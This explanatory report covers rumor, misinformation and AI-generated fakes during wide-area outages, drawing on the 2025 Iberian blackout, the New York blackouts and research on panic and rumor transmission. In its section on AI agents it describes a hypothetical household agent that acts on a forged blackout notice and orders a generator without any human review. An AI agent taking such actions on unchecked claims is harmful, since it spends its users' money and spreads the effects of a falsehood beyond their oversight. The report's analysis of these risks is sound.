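# Synthetic Media and Rumor During Infrastructure Outages

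## What outages, rumors and synthetic media are

When power, telephone, banking or transport systems fail over a wide area, people want to know what has happened, how long it will last and what they should do. Often nobody can tell them yet, so they ask each other. Researchers had studied this exchange of rumors for decades before AI systems could write a news bulletin or fake a satellite picture. Some of the claims now come from AI systems, and people also ask these systems about the outage.

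At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power went out across most of Spain and Portugal. *Left in the Dark* (Heinrich Böll Foundation, 2026) describes people gathering in parks and squares, and commuters walking along metro tunnels to the nearest exit. Many phones kept a signal for a while. Nobody knew the cause, and people started guessing at once. *Did solar power cause the Iberian blackout?* (2025), a fact check by the German broadcaster DW, gives a cyberattack, atmospheric interference and aliens as examples of the guesses. An information void is a period like this, when many people want an explanation and no reliable source has yet given one.

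### Outages, and who is inside them

An infrastructure outage is an unplanned loss of electricity, telecommunications, banking, transport control or online services over a wide area. One failure tends to cause others. The Iberian power cut also disrupted trains, metro systems, mobile networks and traffic lights, according to *Old ISS photo altered to depict blackouts in Spain*, a fact-check by the European Broadcasting Union, the association of public broadcasters. Other outages begin with online services or equipment. In November 2026 Microsoft's services failed for parts of three days, and American regulators briefly grounded all flights because of faulty old equipment. Newsroom America's *PolitiFact debunks Nov. 17 blackout claims* (2026) mentions both because a TikTok post had offered them as proof that a national blackout was under way. The type of outage matters for rumor because people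 can still turn on the television or phone a friend when an online service fails, whereas a long power cut gradually removes their ways of finding out what is happening.

The affected area is where the service is down. In the Iberian blackout, this was most of Spain and Portugal, Andorra and small parts of southern France, according to Science Feedback's *What caused Iberia’s blackout?* (2025). Onlookers are people who follow events from outside the affected area. They have electricity, a working connection and time to spare, and they produce a good deal of the talk. Two hours into the blackout, a British newspaper was asking whether renewable energy could be to blame, as the campaign coalition CAAD noted in *Disinformation During a Crisis* (2025).

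View counts can obscure this distinction. EBU's *Edited space pictures, old content and incorrect captions flourish in Spanish blackout* includes a photograph of people resting on an escalator, with a caption claiming that the outage had stranded Belgians. The post had more than 200,000 views, but Belgium had no blackout, and the figure doesn't show what anyone in Madrid saw, believed or did. Onlookers still matter to people inside the affected area because they telephone relatives, pass on what they have read, and later argue about energy policy. But a fake that spreads widely among onlookers may never reach that area.

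### Why a rumor is not the same as a falsehood

A rumor is an unconfirmed claim that people pass on while they try to understand an uncertain situation. In *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, the psychologists DiFonzo and Bordia (2007) define a rumor by its evidence, which would not stand up to scrutiny whether or not the claim is true. In the week after the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima, survivors discussed several explanations of what had destroyed the city, including that the Allies had sprayed a fine mist of gasoline and that the bomb drew its energy from splitting small particles. Both were rumors because the people repeating them had no secure grounds for either, even though the second was correct.

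A claim from an official source can also be a rumor. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media reported killings and chaos in New Orleans as fact, based on statements by the mayor and the police chief that later turned out to be unsubstantiated. DiFonzo and Bordia count these reports as rumors, even though they were not introduced with a phrase like "I heard that".

For an outage this has a practical consequence. Suppose a neighbor says that the power will be back by six, because her cousin works at the substation. The claim is a rumor, and it may be the best information in the street. A platform or an official who tried to remove every unconfirmed claim would remove some accurate warnings as well, at the moment when confirmed ones are scarce. Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor* treats rumor as a form of group problem solving for much the same reason. (Why some rumors grow more accurate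 as they travel and others less is a question for the theories of rumor.)

Misinformation and disinformation, by contrast, are false by definition. *World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), separates them by intent. People spread misinformation in good faith, but they create or spread disinformation to deceive or do harm. The same message can be both. In November 2026, a forged notice in the name of National Grid, the British electricity network company, warned of a major blackout on 19 November. The company told Full Fact that it expected no such outage, according to *Fake National Grid warning about ‘major blackout’ shared online* (2026). Whoever forged the notice presumably meant to deceive, but a man who forwarded it to his elderly parents so that they could buy candles was spreading misinformation.

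Intent is also hard to observe, so a count of "disinformation" usually includes some guesswork about motives. Sometimes the publisher's record helps to establish intent. Maldita.es (2025), a Spanish fact-checking organization, found that Pravda, a network that distributes Russian propaganda, helped spread false satellite images of the Iberian blackout. Pravda published one on its Catalan-language and Belgian pages hours after it appeared on the social network Pikabu. In other cases the motive looks commercial. Briceño (2026), in *No evidence that a U.S. blackout is expected Nov. 17*, found that the account behind a doctored clip of President Trump announcing a 90-day blackout was promoting cryptocurrency.

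### Claims about causes and claims about what to do

Rumors in an outage can be cause rumors, which explain the event ("it was a cyberattack"), or action rumors, which bear on what people should do next ("the water is about to fail"). This follows DiFonzo and Bordia's distinction between making sense of a situation and managing a threat. Their example of managing a threat is a rumor in Port Jervis, New York, a week after the floods of 1955, that a dam was about to burst. Shibutani describes how the rumor sent the inhabitants streaming out of town.

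A false cause rumor can put blame on a foreign government or on solar farms, and it can last because establishing the real cause takes time. In March 2026, nearly a year after the Iberian blackout, Science Feedback was still adding the results of investigations to its account of the event. An action rumor may be out of date by evening. People may leave home or empty a shop needlessly because of a false one, but they may also be left without water if nobody passes on a true one. The case for waiting until a claim is confirmed is therefore much stronger for causes than for actions.

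A rumor about the cause of an outage can also affect what people do to stay safe. During the Iberian blackout, videos of black smoke over a refinery in Biscay spread with claims of explosions and a massive cyberattack. The EBU reports that the operator explained that its plant was releasing pressure as a safety measure, and that the local fire service agreed. For someone in Seville, the videos were only a theory about the cause, but they could have given someone living beside the refinery a reason to leave.

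Officials often fear that an action rumor will cause panic. The term is narrower than its everyday use suggests and means flight or self-protection that ignores other people and makes matters worse, such as trampling others to get up a dark metro staircase. Fear alone does not count, and neither does hurried buying. In November 2026, people in several American cities bought large amounts of bottled water, tinned food, rice, propane and generators after the 90-day rumor, according to the Hindi-language Indian news outlet Nai Dunia (2026). If they believed the power was about to go off for three months, buying rice was reasonable, even though the claim was false. Panic in the strict sense is rare in blackouts, and bare shop shelves are poor evidence of it.

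### Altered, generated and recycled footage

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that an AI system has generated or substantially altered. Some official definitions are wider. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, includes material altered by any algorithm, which could cover ordinary photo-editing filters. The narrower definition is more useful for studying what AI has changed.

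The Iberian blackout produced a specimen of each type of misleading picture, all of which the EBU describes:

- An altered photograph appeared to show Spain in darkness from the International Space Station. Astronauts had taken the original in July 2014, with Spain lit up as usual, and somebody had since laid a darkening filter over the country. The filter stopped in a perfect line at the Portuguese border. An Argentine news outlet ran the picture.
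- Another view from space was probably AI-generated. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE put it through two detection tools, and it also showed the whole of France without light, which never happened.
- The escalator photograph was recycled footage, meaning a genuine image from another time or place with a false caption. It had been online in France since 2021.

These three fakes about one blackout need to be separated because AI's role in them differs so much. The escalator picture took no editing, and anyone with a basic image editor could have darkened Spain in an image. Counting all three as "AI fakes" would triple AI's apparent contribution.

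The checks differ too. A reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture, so it can expose an altered or recycled photograph. A freshly generated image may have no earlier copy, which leaves detection software or knowledge of which areas had power. Provenance data, which is attached to a file and records where it came from and how it was edited, can help in all these cases if the data survive copying and someone looks at them. But NIST warns that a file can pass every technical test and still mislead out of context. The escalator photograph, for example, came from a real camera. The refinery video is even harder to check because it was genuine, recent and from the right place, and only the interpretation was wrong.

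Real cases do not always fit one category, and a single video can combine real and synthetic footage. In a video from May 2026, an electrician in a kilt threatens to shut down a whole building and storms off. Thompson (2026), in *Blackout Scene ADDED To Later Copies Of Video Of Kilt-Wearing Electrician*, found that the quarrel was on the earliest copy and that somebody had added an AI-generated ending in which the power fails. Fact-checkers often call such clips "manipulated", which does not specify whether AI was used. AI use is even harder to identify in text, since a forged notice of four sentences seldom gives any clue to whether a person or a program wrote it.

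### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as searching, messaging or buying, beyond answering questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans and works through several steps with little or no human oversight. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents similarly and reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Manus, which can search the web, write software and make purchases online.

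Agents are relevant to rumor because they can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot that repeats a false blackout warning does harm only if somebody acts on the answer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) draws this contrast for AI systems in general. In a hypothetical case, a household tells its agent to get the family ready for next week's power cut, and the agent finds the forged National Grid notice and orders a generator without any person judging the notice. In a real outage, this would apply mostly to onlookers and to people who expect to lose power, because a household without a connection can't use an agent that runs in a distant data center.

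### How AI could change the exchange

The broad question of what AI does to rumor in an outage is really three questions, and the answers may point in different directions.

AI can affect the supply of claims by making convincing items cheap to produce and easy to vary. In March 2026 a Facebook page posted a 16-second news report in which two AI-generated presenters announced that the Philippines would run out of oil and lose power for up to three months. VERA Files' *Reel on ‘nationwide brownout’ due to fuel shortage AI-GENERATED* (2026) reports that the page was one day old, that it posted the reel four times in two versions over two days, and that a link promising a list of affected places led to a shopping site. The posts were shared 68,200 times, but that number doesn't show how many rumors would have circulated without AI. Filipinos had just heard real warnings of higher fuel and electricity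 prices, and a typed message might have been enough to spread the rumor. AI adds to the supply only when it creates claims that people would not otherwise have seen, or makes claims more persuasive than an old photograph would have. It can also add accurate material, such as by translating an official notice into a dozen languages.

The ways people check claims change as well. A person who doubts a video can now ask a chatbot about it, which helps if the answer is right. Detection tools and provenance data are meant to help too. But once people know that fakes are common, they can more easily dismiss genuine evidence as fake, as might happen with a real video of a burning substation. This effect, called the liar's dividend, works against all of these checks. In the affected area, a failing network also cuts off the chatbot, image search and fact-checking websites together, leaving people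 to rely on word of mouth.

People's behavior matters most, but researchers observe it least. People can share a post without believing it, and many who believe a claim never act on it. Some of the Philippine shares, for example, may have come from people making fun of the presenters. If people in a blackout mostly trust the radio and one another, AI could greatly multiply false claims with almost no effect on behavior. But a single well-timed fake about the water supply could do more damage than ten thousand fake satellite pictures.

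### What the evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers outages, rumors and synthetic media together. Field studies of past blackouts best show how people behave without power, but most of those blackouts happened before generative AI. Experiments and mathematical models of rumor can isolate a mechanism, such as how anxiety affects whether people pass a claim along, but under much more controlled conditions than a real blackout. Measurements of telephone and internet networks show who could have received a message, but not who read it.

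Fact-checks from recent outages prove that a particular claim existed and often show where it came from. They are a poor guide to how common such claims were, since fact-checkers pick items that are popular, checkable or odd. Counts of AI fakes in wars, storms and earthquakes give some idea of what people will make when an emergency draws attention, though much of the audience for those fakes has electricity. Laboratory tests measure whether people and software can tell a fake from a genuine picture when asked to, and the results become outdated as generators improve. Audits of chatbots and agents show how a system responds to a test request on a given day, but not whether a frightened user would follow its advice.

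There is little direct evidence from long blackouts in which synthetic media circulated heavily among people without power. In the Iberian blackout, power returned to nearly all of the affected area within 24 hours. The rumored 90-day American blackout never happened, so the rumors about it spread among people who had power. Much of what we can say about longer outages is therefore inference. As batteries run down and phone masts fail, fewer fakes would reach people, but the information void would also last longer and people would be more eager for whatever did arrive. Nobody has yet observed which effect is stronger.

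## How people behave in blackouts

Most of the evidence that people rarely panic comes from fires, floods, earthquakes and bombing raids, and little of it from power cuts. Much of this evidence comes from the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, which has studied disasters in the field since 1963. *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993) draws on more than 535 of these field studies and concludes that wild flight and hysterical breakdown are extremely rare when a disaster hits a whole community. People were frightened, but they looked for relatives, took in neighbors and often headed toward the damage to help. Survivors' own searches typically accounted for more than 90 percent of rescues.

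By 2002 the center's count had reached nearly 700 studies. Quarantelli told the sociologist Lee Clarke that he would be hard pressed to cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of panic among them. Clarke (2002) cautions in *Panic* that nobody has surveyed disasters as a whole, so there is no figure for how often panic occurs. The claim that panic is rare rests on the judgment of people who have studied many disasters, often by talking to survivors.

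Survivors may prefer to remember themselves as calm, but Clarke also found people who used the word "panic" and then described something else. In 1999 an American Airlines jet ran off the runway at Little Rock and caught fire, killing 11 of the 145 people aboard. One passenger told investigators that panic set in, then described how he and several other men tried to widen a hole in the fuselage and how he let a flight attendant and six to eight others out ahead of him.

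Even deadly crowds are often orderly. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. About 1,200 were in the room with the most crowded exits, and most of them filed out calmly until smoke and flames came in, when some began to scream and push. Clarke thinks more would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner. Two years later, 11 people died in a crush outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati. Those near the front formed a human cordon around people who had fallen, but the thousands behind them couldn't see this and kept pressing forward. A message that sends many people to the same place can therefore lead to deaths even if nobody panics.

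### The conditions for panic

Quarantelli says panic requires an unusual combination of circumstances. People must see a very sudden and direct threat to their lives in a small space, and believe that they can still escape by their own efforts and that nobody around them can help. Popular accounts usually mention closing exits, which fits only while people still see a way out.

A blackout seldom meets these conditions. Losing power does not immediately threaten most people's lives, and the affected area is far too large to escape by running. Neighbors and passers-by are usually nearby. The Northeast blackout of 1965 trapped thousands of people in train tunnels, where they were confined but had no fire or flood to flee. The exceptions would be places where a second emergency follows the power cut, such as a stalled metro train filling with smoke or a crowded bar where a candle has set the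 curtains on fire.

### 1965: calm, with rumors of attack

On 9 November 1965 the lights went out for 30 million Americans, according to the American Presidency Project's *Statement by the President in Response to Federal Power Commission Report* (1965). It was the middle of the Cold War, and many people suspected an attack. In Time's report on the blackout, *The Northeast*, a conductor on a stranded commuter train shouted that a Communist had "pulled the switch from here to Canada". Some New Yorkers claimed to have seen a satellite pass over as the lights failed and blamed the Russians. Many insisted that the government was testing whether Americans could stand up to an air raid. The trade paper *Women's Wear Daily* blamed a secret Pentagon weapon called "Fireball", which supposedly drew all of New York's power and fired it into space in two beams.

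These were rumors about the cause of the blackout, and several were frightening. Yet Time describes students directing traffic, men and youths guarding neighborhood shops, and commuters bedding down in Pennsylvania Station by the headlights of two Volkswagens. New York police made a quarter as many arrests as on a normal night, though they were busy with other work, so the drop in arrests may overstate the drop in crime. The worst disorder was in a prison near Boston, where 320 inmates rioted for four hours.

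People acted on false claims about what to do. In Burlington, Vermont, a radio station broadcast a prankster's appeal for flashlights, and residents took 200 of them to a hospital where the lights had only dimmed for a moment. A Rochester station aired unverified reports of widespread looting in Black neighborhoods where there had been riots the year before, and the squads of police who rushed in found only a few broken windows.

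Time's account is journalism, with many good anecdotes but little measurement, and it doesn't indicate how many people believed the talk of sabotage. It does show that rumors of a Soviet attack could circulate in a blacked-out city without causing people to flee. Burlington's residents responded generously to a false claim, though their response did no good. The Rochester rumor mattered because the police acted on it.

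### 1977: looting and arson

New York lost power again at about 9:36 p.m. on 13 July 1977, during a heat wave, and this time there was serious disorder. *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout* (Corwin and Miles, 1978), a study for the US Department of Energy, collected figures from the police, the fire department and dozens of other organizations. The table compares these figures with those for 1965 and for an ordinary day.

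| New York City | 1965 blackout | 1977 blackout | Ordinary day in 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 hours | about 25 hours | |
| Looting and arson | negligible | 1,809 incidents | |
| Arrests | a quarter of a normal night's, according to Time | 2,931 | about 600 |
| Fires reported | 241 | 1,037 | 350 |
| Calls to 911 | no figure | 70,680 | 18,500 |

The blackout's measured cost was at least $350 million, almost half of it from looting and arson. The injured included 436 police officers, 204 civilians and 80 firefighters. As people sought news, requests for a recorded telephone news message rose from an average of about 10,000 to more than 800,000.

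New Yorkers began arguing at once about the reasons for the looting. Mr. Beller's Neighborhood (2004) collects some of their explanations. A city councilman from Brooklyn called the looters "jackals", while an eighteen-year-old who worked in a shop on Utica Avenue said they had no summer jobs. A state assemblyman pointed out that looters had wiped out Black-owned shops too, and asked how anyone could blame poverty for that. In *Blackout Illuminates Problems in City's Neighborhoods* (City Limits, 1977), community leaders in East Harlem deplored the looting but said that people did not have enough and felt cheated. Newspapers elsewhere interpreted the events to fit their own concerns. Corwin and Miles found that the *Chicago Tribune* blamed a permissive society and the *Boston Globe* blamed poverty.

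Some statistical evidence supports the argument from poverty. *Geography of Civility Revisited* (Wohlenberg, 1982) compared zones of the city and found that differences in the number of poor residents accounted for half of the variation in the number of looted stores. Comparing zones can't show who did the looting, though, and arrest records don't settle that question either. Corwin and Miles thought the looters came from every income class, but Wohlenberg found that the arrest figures overrepresented settled working-class people, so they were a poor guide to looters in general.

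The looting in New York during the 1977 blackout was not panic, because the looters were not fleeing from anything, and these accounts do not trace it to a rumor. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that people in blackouts can always be relied on to behave well. It also does not fit Quarantelli's generalization that looting is very rare in disasters and that outsiders do the little that occurs.

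### 2003 and later studies

The next major blackout in the region, on 14 August 2003, affected 50 million people, according to History Hit's *How Did the Northeast of America Go Dark During 1965?*. New York was calm. *Why no looting during the Blackout of 2003?* (2003), a blog post, summarizes the explanations David Greenberg offered in *Slate* that week. The power had failed in the late afternoon, so people had hours of daylight to get home, and police turned out in force, which they had not done in 1977, when they were in a dispute with the city. Greenberg also thought the city and its population had changed. These explanations are plausible, but three blackouts are too few to separate the effects of the hour, the police and the economy.

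People are unlikely to panic in a blackout, and altruism will probably outweigh crime, according to Rubin and Rogers, whose 2019 review covered 47 studies of how the public responds to power cuts. They also concluded that people mainly want to know what has happened and when the power will return. They called the evidence thin. Most of the studies used small samples of whoever was available, and people with a dramatic story may have been keener to take part. *Resilience of the Future Energy System* (Cox, 2021), which reviewed 104 works for the UK Energy Research Centre, relies heavily on Rubin and Rogers. It also covers a study by Yuill, who walked the streets of Brooklyn during the 2003 blackout and described a spirit of community that he did not normally find in New York.

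Cox concludes by giving more weight to the state of the society before a blackout. Blackouts have tended to bring people together, but they have also been associated with violence and crime where there was already poverty, racial tension, corruption or cuts to public services. This fits both 1977 and 2003 better than any general statement about human nature. A calm blackout in one city is therefore weak evidence of how people would behave in another.

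Surveys from the Netherlands give a less dramatic picture. On 12 December 2007, a military helicopter flew into a high-voltage line in the Bommelerwaard, a river district in the center of the country. DutchNews' *Power failure total rises slightly* (2008) reports that 30,000 households lost power for 40 hours, while FlightGlobal reports that more than 50,000 homes lost it for two days. The research note *Citizens' response to a large electrical power outage in the Netherlands* (Helsloot and Beerens, 2009) examines how residents prepared and responded. The outage also gave Dutch researchers a case to compare with a later one.

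On a snowy Saturday evening in January 2010, 80,000 to 100,000 people in the Bollenstreek, the bulb-growing region near the coast, lost power for up to six hours. Students asked more than 300 of them much the same questions as in the earlier survey. *Vergelijkend onderzoek stroomuitval Bollenstreek* (2010), published in the Dutch crisis-management journal *Magazine nationale veiligheid en crisisbeheersing*, reports that people looked after themselves well in both outages. One resident of Lisse told the local paper that he and his neighbors had sat together over a bottle of wine.

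More than half of those questioned in 2010 had looked for information, and 43 percent named neighbors, friends and family as their most important source. Fewer than one in ten mentioned the channels that the municipalities had used. Although 63 percent had seen or heard emergency vehicles driving through the streets with their lights flashing, many did not realize that they could stop one and ask for information. Only 41 percent said that what they learned met their needs. People coped while relying on the kind of talk through which rumors spread.

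### How far the claim reaches

The finding that panic is rare depends partly on what counts as panic. The New England Historical Society's *The Great Northeastern Blackout of 1965* says that a lack of information caused some people to panic, by which it means they thought Communists or a UFO had cut the power. Panic is common if such beliefs count, but the strict definition excludes them.

The claim that panic is rare risks being true by definition. Drury, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, point out that "panic" is often a judgment made after the event, when everyone knows which exit was safe. People with little information may act reasonably and still look foolish later. But if any flight can be called reasonable, no evidence could show panic, and its rarity tells us little. Quarantelli eventually decided that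 social scientists should stop using "panic" as a concept.

Across many kinds of emergency, researchers have found that people in danger usually help one another. This evidence is more useful because it could have shown that people usually abandon or trample one another. There are exceptions. Drury and colleagues mention evacuations in which people acted individually and failed to coordinate, and Clarke mentions uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm during the Second World War.

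The field studies mainly covered flight, rescue, helping and crime, so they provide little evidence of how common hoarding and runs on fuel or cash are. Officials worry about both. Before 2000, when many people expected a date fault to disable computers, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan, was concerned that people would rush to withdraw their money.

Unlike panic, a run on cash or fuel doesn't require people to be terrified or selfish, which makes false claims more dangerous. A driver who hears that filling stations will be dry by evening has good reason to go now, even if she doubts the claim but expects others to believe it. If enough drivers do this, they can empty the pumps and seem to confirm the rumor. The fear is also realistic because most pumps need electricity, and in 1977 rescue crews in New York had trouble getting fuel for that reason. During an outage, pumps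 and cash machines without power limit a run, so runs are more likely just before an expected outage or in towns at the edge of one.

Short outages also may not show how people behave in long ones. Nearly all the outages in New York and the Netherlands ended within two days. Cox cites a Swedish study in which people started to struggle with water, heat and light after around 24 hours. After storms in the west of Scotland in 2012, some homes had no power, gas, water, telephone or road access for more than seven days. Villagers praised the workers and one another but were angry with the power company. One villager said that by the fourth day it made little sense to talk of helping vulnerable people, because everyone had become vulnerable.

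Those were small rural places, and supplies could eventually come from outside. Evidence about a long outage across a whole region and its cities is scarce, and most claims are conjecture. A German study of such a scenario predicted complete social breakdown within four days, which Cox considers bleak compared with most real cases. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a 2023 review, finds that the generous phase after a disaster usually ends after a few weeks and does not occur everywhere. The research gives no reason to expect mass panic on the fourth day, but it offers little reassurance about theft, anger at the authorities or whether people would share food in the second week.

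### Elite panic

Officials who expect the public to panic can cause harm themselves. Clarke and another sociologist, Caron Chess, are associated with the term "elite panic," used here to mean a fear of public disorder that leads officials to withhold information or overreact. Clarke's earlier article gives an example from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where the utility's representatives, hoping to keep people calm, did not tell the public or even government officials how serious the accident was.

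The belief that crowds panic is widespread among both the public and the people who manage crowds. For *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*, Drury, Novelli and Stott surveyed 448 people in the United Kingdom: police officers, civilian safety professionals, football stewards, students and other members of the public. Respondents rated statements such as "When there is an emergency, mass panic is inevitable" on a seven-point scale. Stewards, students and the public agreed that crowds panic, while police and safety professionals, on average, neither agreed nor disagreed.

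The professionals were less skeptical about other parts of this view of crowds. All five groups agreed that emotion and instinct overcome reason in an emergency crowd, and that feelings and false rumors spread through it by contagion. Having lived through an emergency made no difference to the answers. People who saw crowds as irrational also tended to favor coercion and tight control by experts, though the survey can't show that the belief leads to the preference. The researchers recruited most respondents through training events, football clubs and personal contacts, so the results don't give national percentages.

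When officials withhold information, people become more anxious, come up with their own explanations, and may stop cooperating. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident* describes evidence from small chemical incidents that people may refuse decontamination when nobody tells them why they need it. Officials who stay silent to prevent disorder can therefore contribute to it. In a blackout, their silence also leaves people without information for longer.

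Drury and colleagues write in their 2019 review that after Hurricane Katrina, the authorities used exaggerated beliefs about looting and disorder to justify a coercive response instead of a humanitarian one, and that many more people died as a result.

Precautions against disorder can be reasonable rather than a sign of elite panic. New York needed police on the streets in 1977 because there was real disorder. According to the New York press coverage that Corwin and Miles summarized, the police commander avoided bloodshed by ordering his officers not to shoot looters. A commander can prepare for looting and still tell the public everything he knows. Problems arise when he treats an unchecked report as fact or assumes that people will misuse the truth.

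### What a falsehood would have to do

None of these studies tested synthetic media, so what follows is inferred from Quarantelli's conditions. To cause panic in the strict sense, an AI-made falsehood would have to reach many people in the same confined place at nearly the same moment. It would have to convince them that something there was about to kill them, that they could get out only if they moved immediately, and that nobody nearby could help. It would also have to do this before they checked for signs of danger, such as smoke, or asked the person beside them.

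A cloned voice on the loudspeakers of a packed underground station, announcing a gas leak and one open exit, is much more likely to cause panic than a fake satellite picture of a dark continent. Even the announcement might not cause panic, since most people in the Kentucky supper club lined up for the exits in a real fire. But it could still kill people if several thousand walked briskly toward one staircase, because those at the back would not know that someone had fallen at the front, as in Cincinnati.

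Other harms require much less. A forged notice that fuel will run out tonight only has to be plausible enough for drivers to think other drivers will believe it. A fabricated video of looting may need to convince only one police commander or mayor, who then sends officers to the wrong district or holds back an honest announcement for fear of the public's reaction. In Rochester in 1965, police went in on the basis of an unverified radio report.

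## Why rumors start, spread and change

Researchers largely agree that rumors appear when something has happened that matters to people and they can't find out enough about it. They agree less about whether a rumor becomes more or less accurate as people pass it on. The answer affects how much anyone should trust word of mouth during an outage.

### Importance and ambiguity

In the 1940s the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed what researchers now call the basic law of rumor. The amount of rumor in circulation (R) varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned (i), multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence (a):

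R ~ i × a

Because the rule multiplies importance by ambiguity, a rumor needs both. An unexplained power cut on another continent may start no rumors among people who are unaffected by it. A planned two-hour cut matters to the whole street, but people have little to guess at if every door has a notice. An unexplained blackout in one's own city is both important and ambiguous.

Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor* accepts that these are the right variables but notes that nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship. Some evidence for importance comes from the 1940s, when the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues studied a housing-project rumor that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Sixty-two percent of residents with children aged one to five had heard it, compared with 28 percent of other residents. *Rumors Have Rules*, in Issues in Science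 and Technology, describes a framework for assessing rumors that still uses uncertainty and significance from Allport and Postman's rule, and adds low trust in official information.

Trust matters because a situation can be ambiguous even when news is plentiful. Donovan (2007), in *How Idle is Idle Talk?*, a critical history of rumor research, points out that plentiful news can be confusing when sources contradict one another. Sometimes people create the ambiguity themselves. In 1969 a rumor spread that Paul McCartney of the Beatles had died three years earlier and been replaced by a look-alike. McCartney was alive and information about him was plentiful, but believers distrusted the usual channels, and denials only strengthened the claim of a cover-up. In an outage, then, a clear explanation from the network operator should reduce rumor among people who trust the operator, but it may give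 people who don't something new to argue about.

### Improvised news

Shibutani (1966), in *Improvised news*, examined how people in a crisis reach an understanding they can act on. In his account, people ordinarily get news from newspapers, broadcasters or officials, and turn to one another when they want more than these sources supply. Censorship or physical damage from a disaster can cause this shortage. A blackout gives people an urgent reason to want news and also switches off their televisions.

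In this account, people combine what they have seen and heard, drop details that don't fit, and settle on the version that seems most plausible. But what seems plausible depends on what they already believe, so a group that shares a mistaken assumption can work hard on a problem and still get it wrong. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in 1914 expected no resistance, and the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics shocked them. They concluded that Catholic priests were inciting civilians to murder, partly because of what they thought they knew about French irregular fighters in 1870. The Americans who blamed the Soviet Union for the 1965 blackout reasoned in much the same way.

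Shibutani also thought that the level of excitement changed how people handled rumors. When excitement is mild, they rely on their usual contacts and judge reports critically. In a catastrophe, they talk to anyone and may act on claims they would normally question. When bored, they pass on stories they don't believe, for entertainment. A long blackout could produce each of these moods at different times, so people might share a claim as a serious warning and repeat it hours later as a joke.

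The Indian psychologist Jamuna Prasad studied rumor after the Bihar earthquake of 1934. He argued that a change in people's surroundings leaves them with a distracting sense of incompleteness, which they try to relieve by explaining the change. This helps explain why people in a blackout, such as a family on the ninth floor who need water, want to know whether a storm or a cyberattack caused the outage even when the answer is of no practical use to them.

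Bordia and DiFonzo (2002), in *When social psychology became less social*, discuss how late rumor researchers were to take up Prasad's work. According to Donovan, they suggest that more attention to research outside North America might have kept the field from focusing so heavily on individuals' failings. That focus is clearest in the best-known experiments.

### Retelling a picture

The psychologist William Stern ran the first serial retelling studies in 1902. In the version that Allport and Postman made famous, one person looks at a picture and describes it from memory to a second, who has not seen it. The second person tells a third, and so on. About 70 percent of the details disappeared in the first five or six retellings.

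Allport and Postman described three changes. Accounts became shorter and simpler (leveling), a few details survived and gained prominence (sharpening), and tellers bent the story toward what they already expected or cared about (assimilation). Their paper, reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), gives examples. When the participants were police officers, the story came to center on a policeman in the picture and his nightstick. Another picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the runs, the last report put the razor in the Black man's hand. Allport and Postman allowed that this might come from a common stereotype rather than from hatred.

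They concluded that rumor is "never under any circumstances a valid guide for belief or conduct". This conclusion depends partly on their definition, because rumor is bound to be unreliable if accurate reports don't count. They admitted that some reports turn out to be trustworthy, but thought that a newspaper or radio station had usually kept the tellers accurate, and doubted whether such reports should count as rumors.

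### Rumors in a school and an army

Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, studied a rumor at a girls' school. The principal abruptly took four students out of class, and the researchers planted a rumor that this had to do with some missing examinations. The rumor spread far more when the matter was important to the girls, as the basic law predicts, but the researchers found no sign that it had become distorted.

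The girls also came up with many new rumors, again mostly when the matter was important. The original claim stayed intact, but other explanations appeared alongside it, so a girl who wanted to know what had happened still had to choose among them.

Theodore Caplow studied rumor among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War and found that many reports became more accurate as they spread. The men had good reason to check what they heard. They dropped details that officers denied, and they stopped relying on people who had been wrong before. The main exception was numbers, which became distorted.

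Other rumors grow. Peterson and Gist found that after a 15-year-old girl was murdered, people kept adding details about the prime suspect, including his marriage and his absence from a party at the time of the crime. Shibutani reconciles this with the laboratory results by suggesting that individual items may get shorter while people keep adding new ones.

According to DiFonzo and Bordia, a rumor can become more accurate as people sort through it. RIT's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them* gives the example of a small plane that hit a New York apartment building. People first asked whether it was a plane or a helicopter, and whether it was an accident or a terrorist attack, before the facts were established. But New Yorkers had electricity and plenty of reporters that day. In a blackout, the same process would take longer, and some questions might not be settled until the power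 came back.

People can also drop the uncertainty from a rumor when they repeat it. *Heard it through the grapevine* (Amble, 2011) reports a Kellogg School of Management study which found that rumors turn into "fact" because people don't tell others how certain they are. For example, "My cousin thinks the power might be back by six" becomes "The power will be back by six". A test for distorted content might find no distortion because the time is unchanged, but the listener now has much less reason to store water.

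### Why the results differ

De Fleur (1962), in *Mass Communication and The Study of Rumor*, noticed that rumors tend to shrink in laboratories and grow in the field. The laboratory studies used complex messages and artificial groups. Each participant in a retelling chain heard a list of details once, had no stake in them, and could not go back to ask what the first person saw. In the field studies, schoolgirls had one short claim to remember about people they knew, and they could discuss it repeatedly. Soldiers could also compare several sources and sometimes ask an officer.

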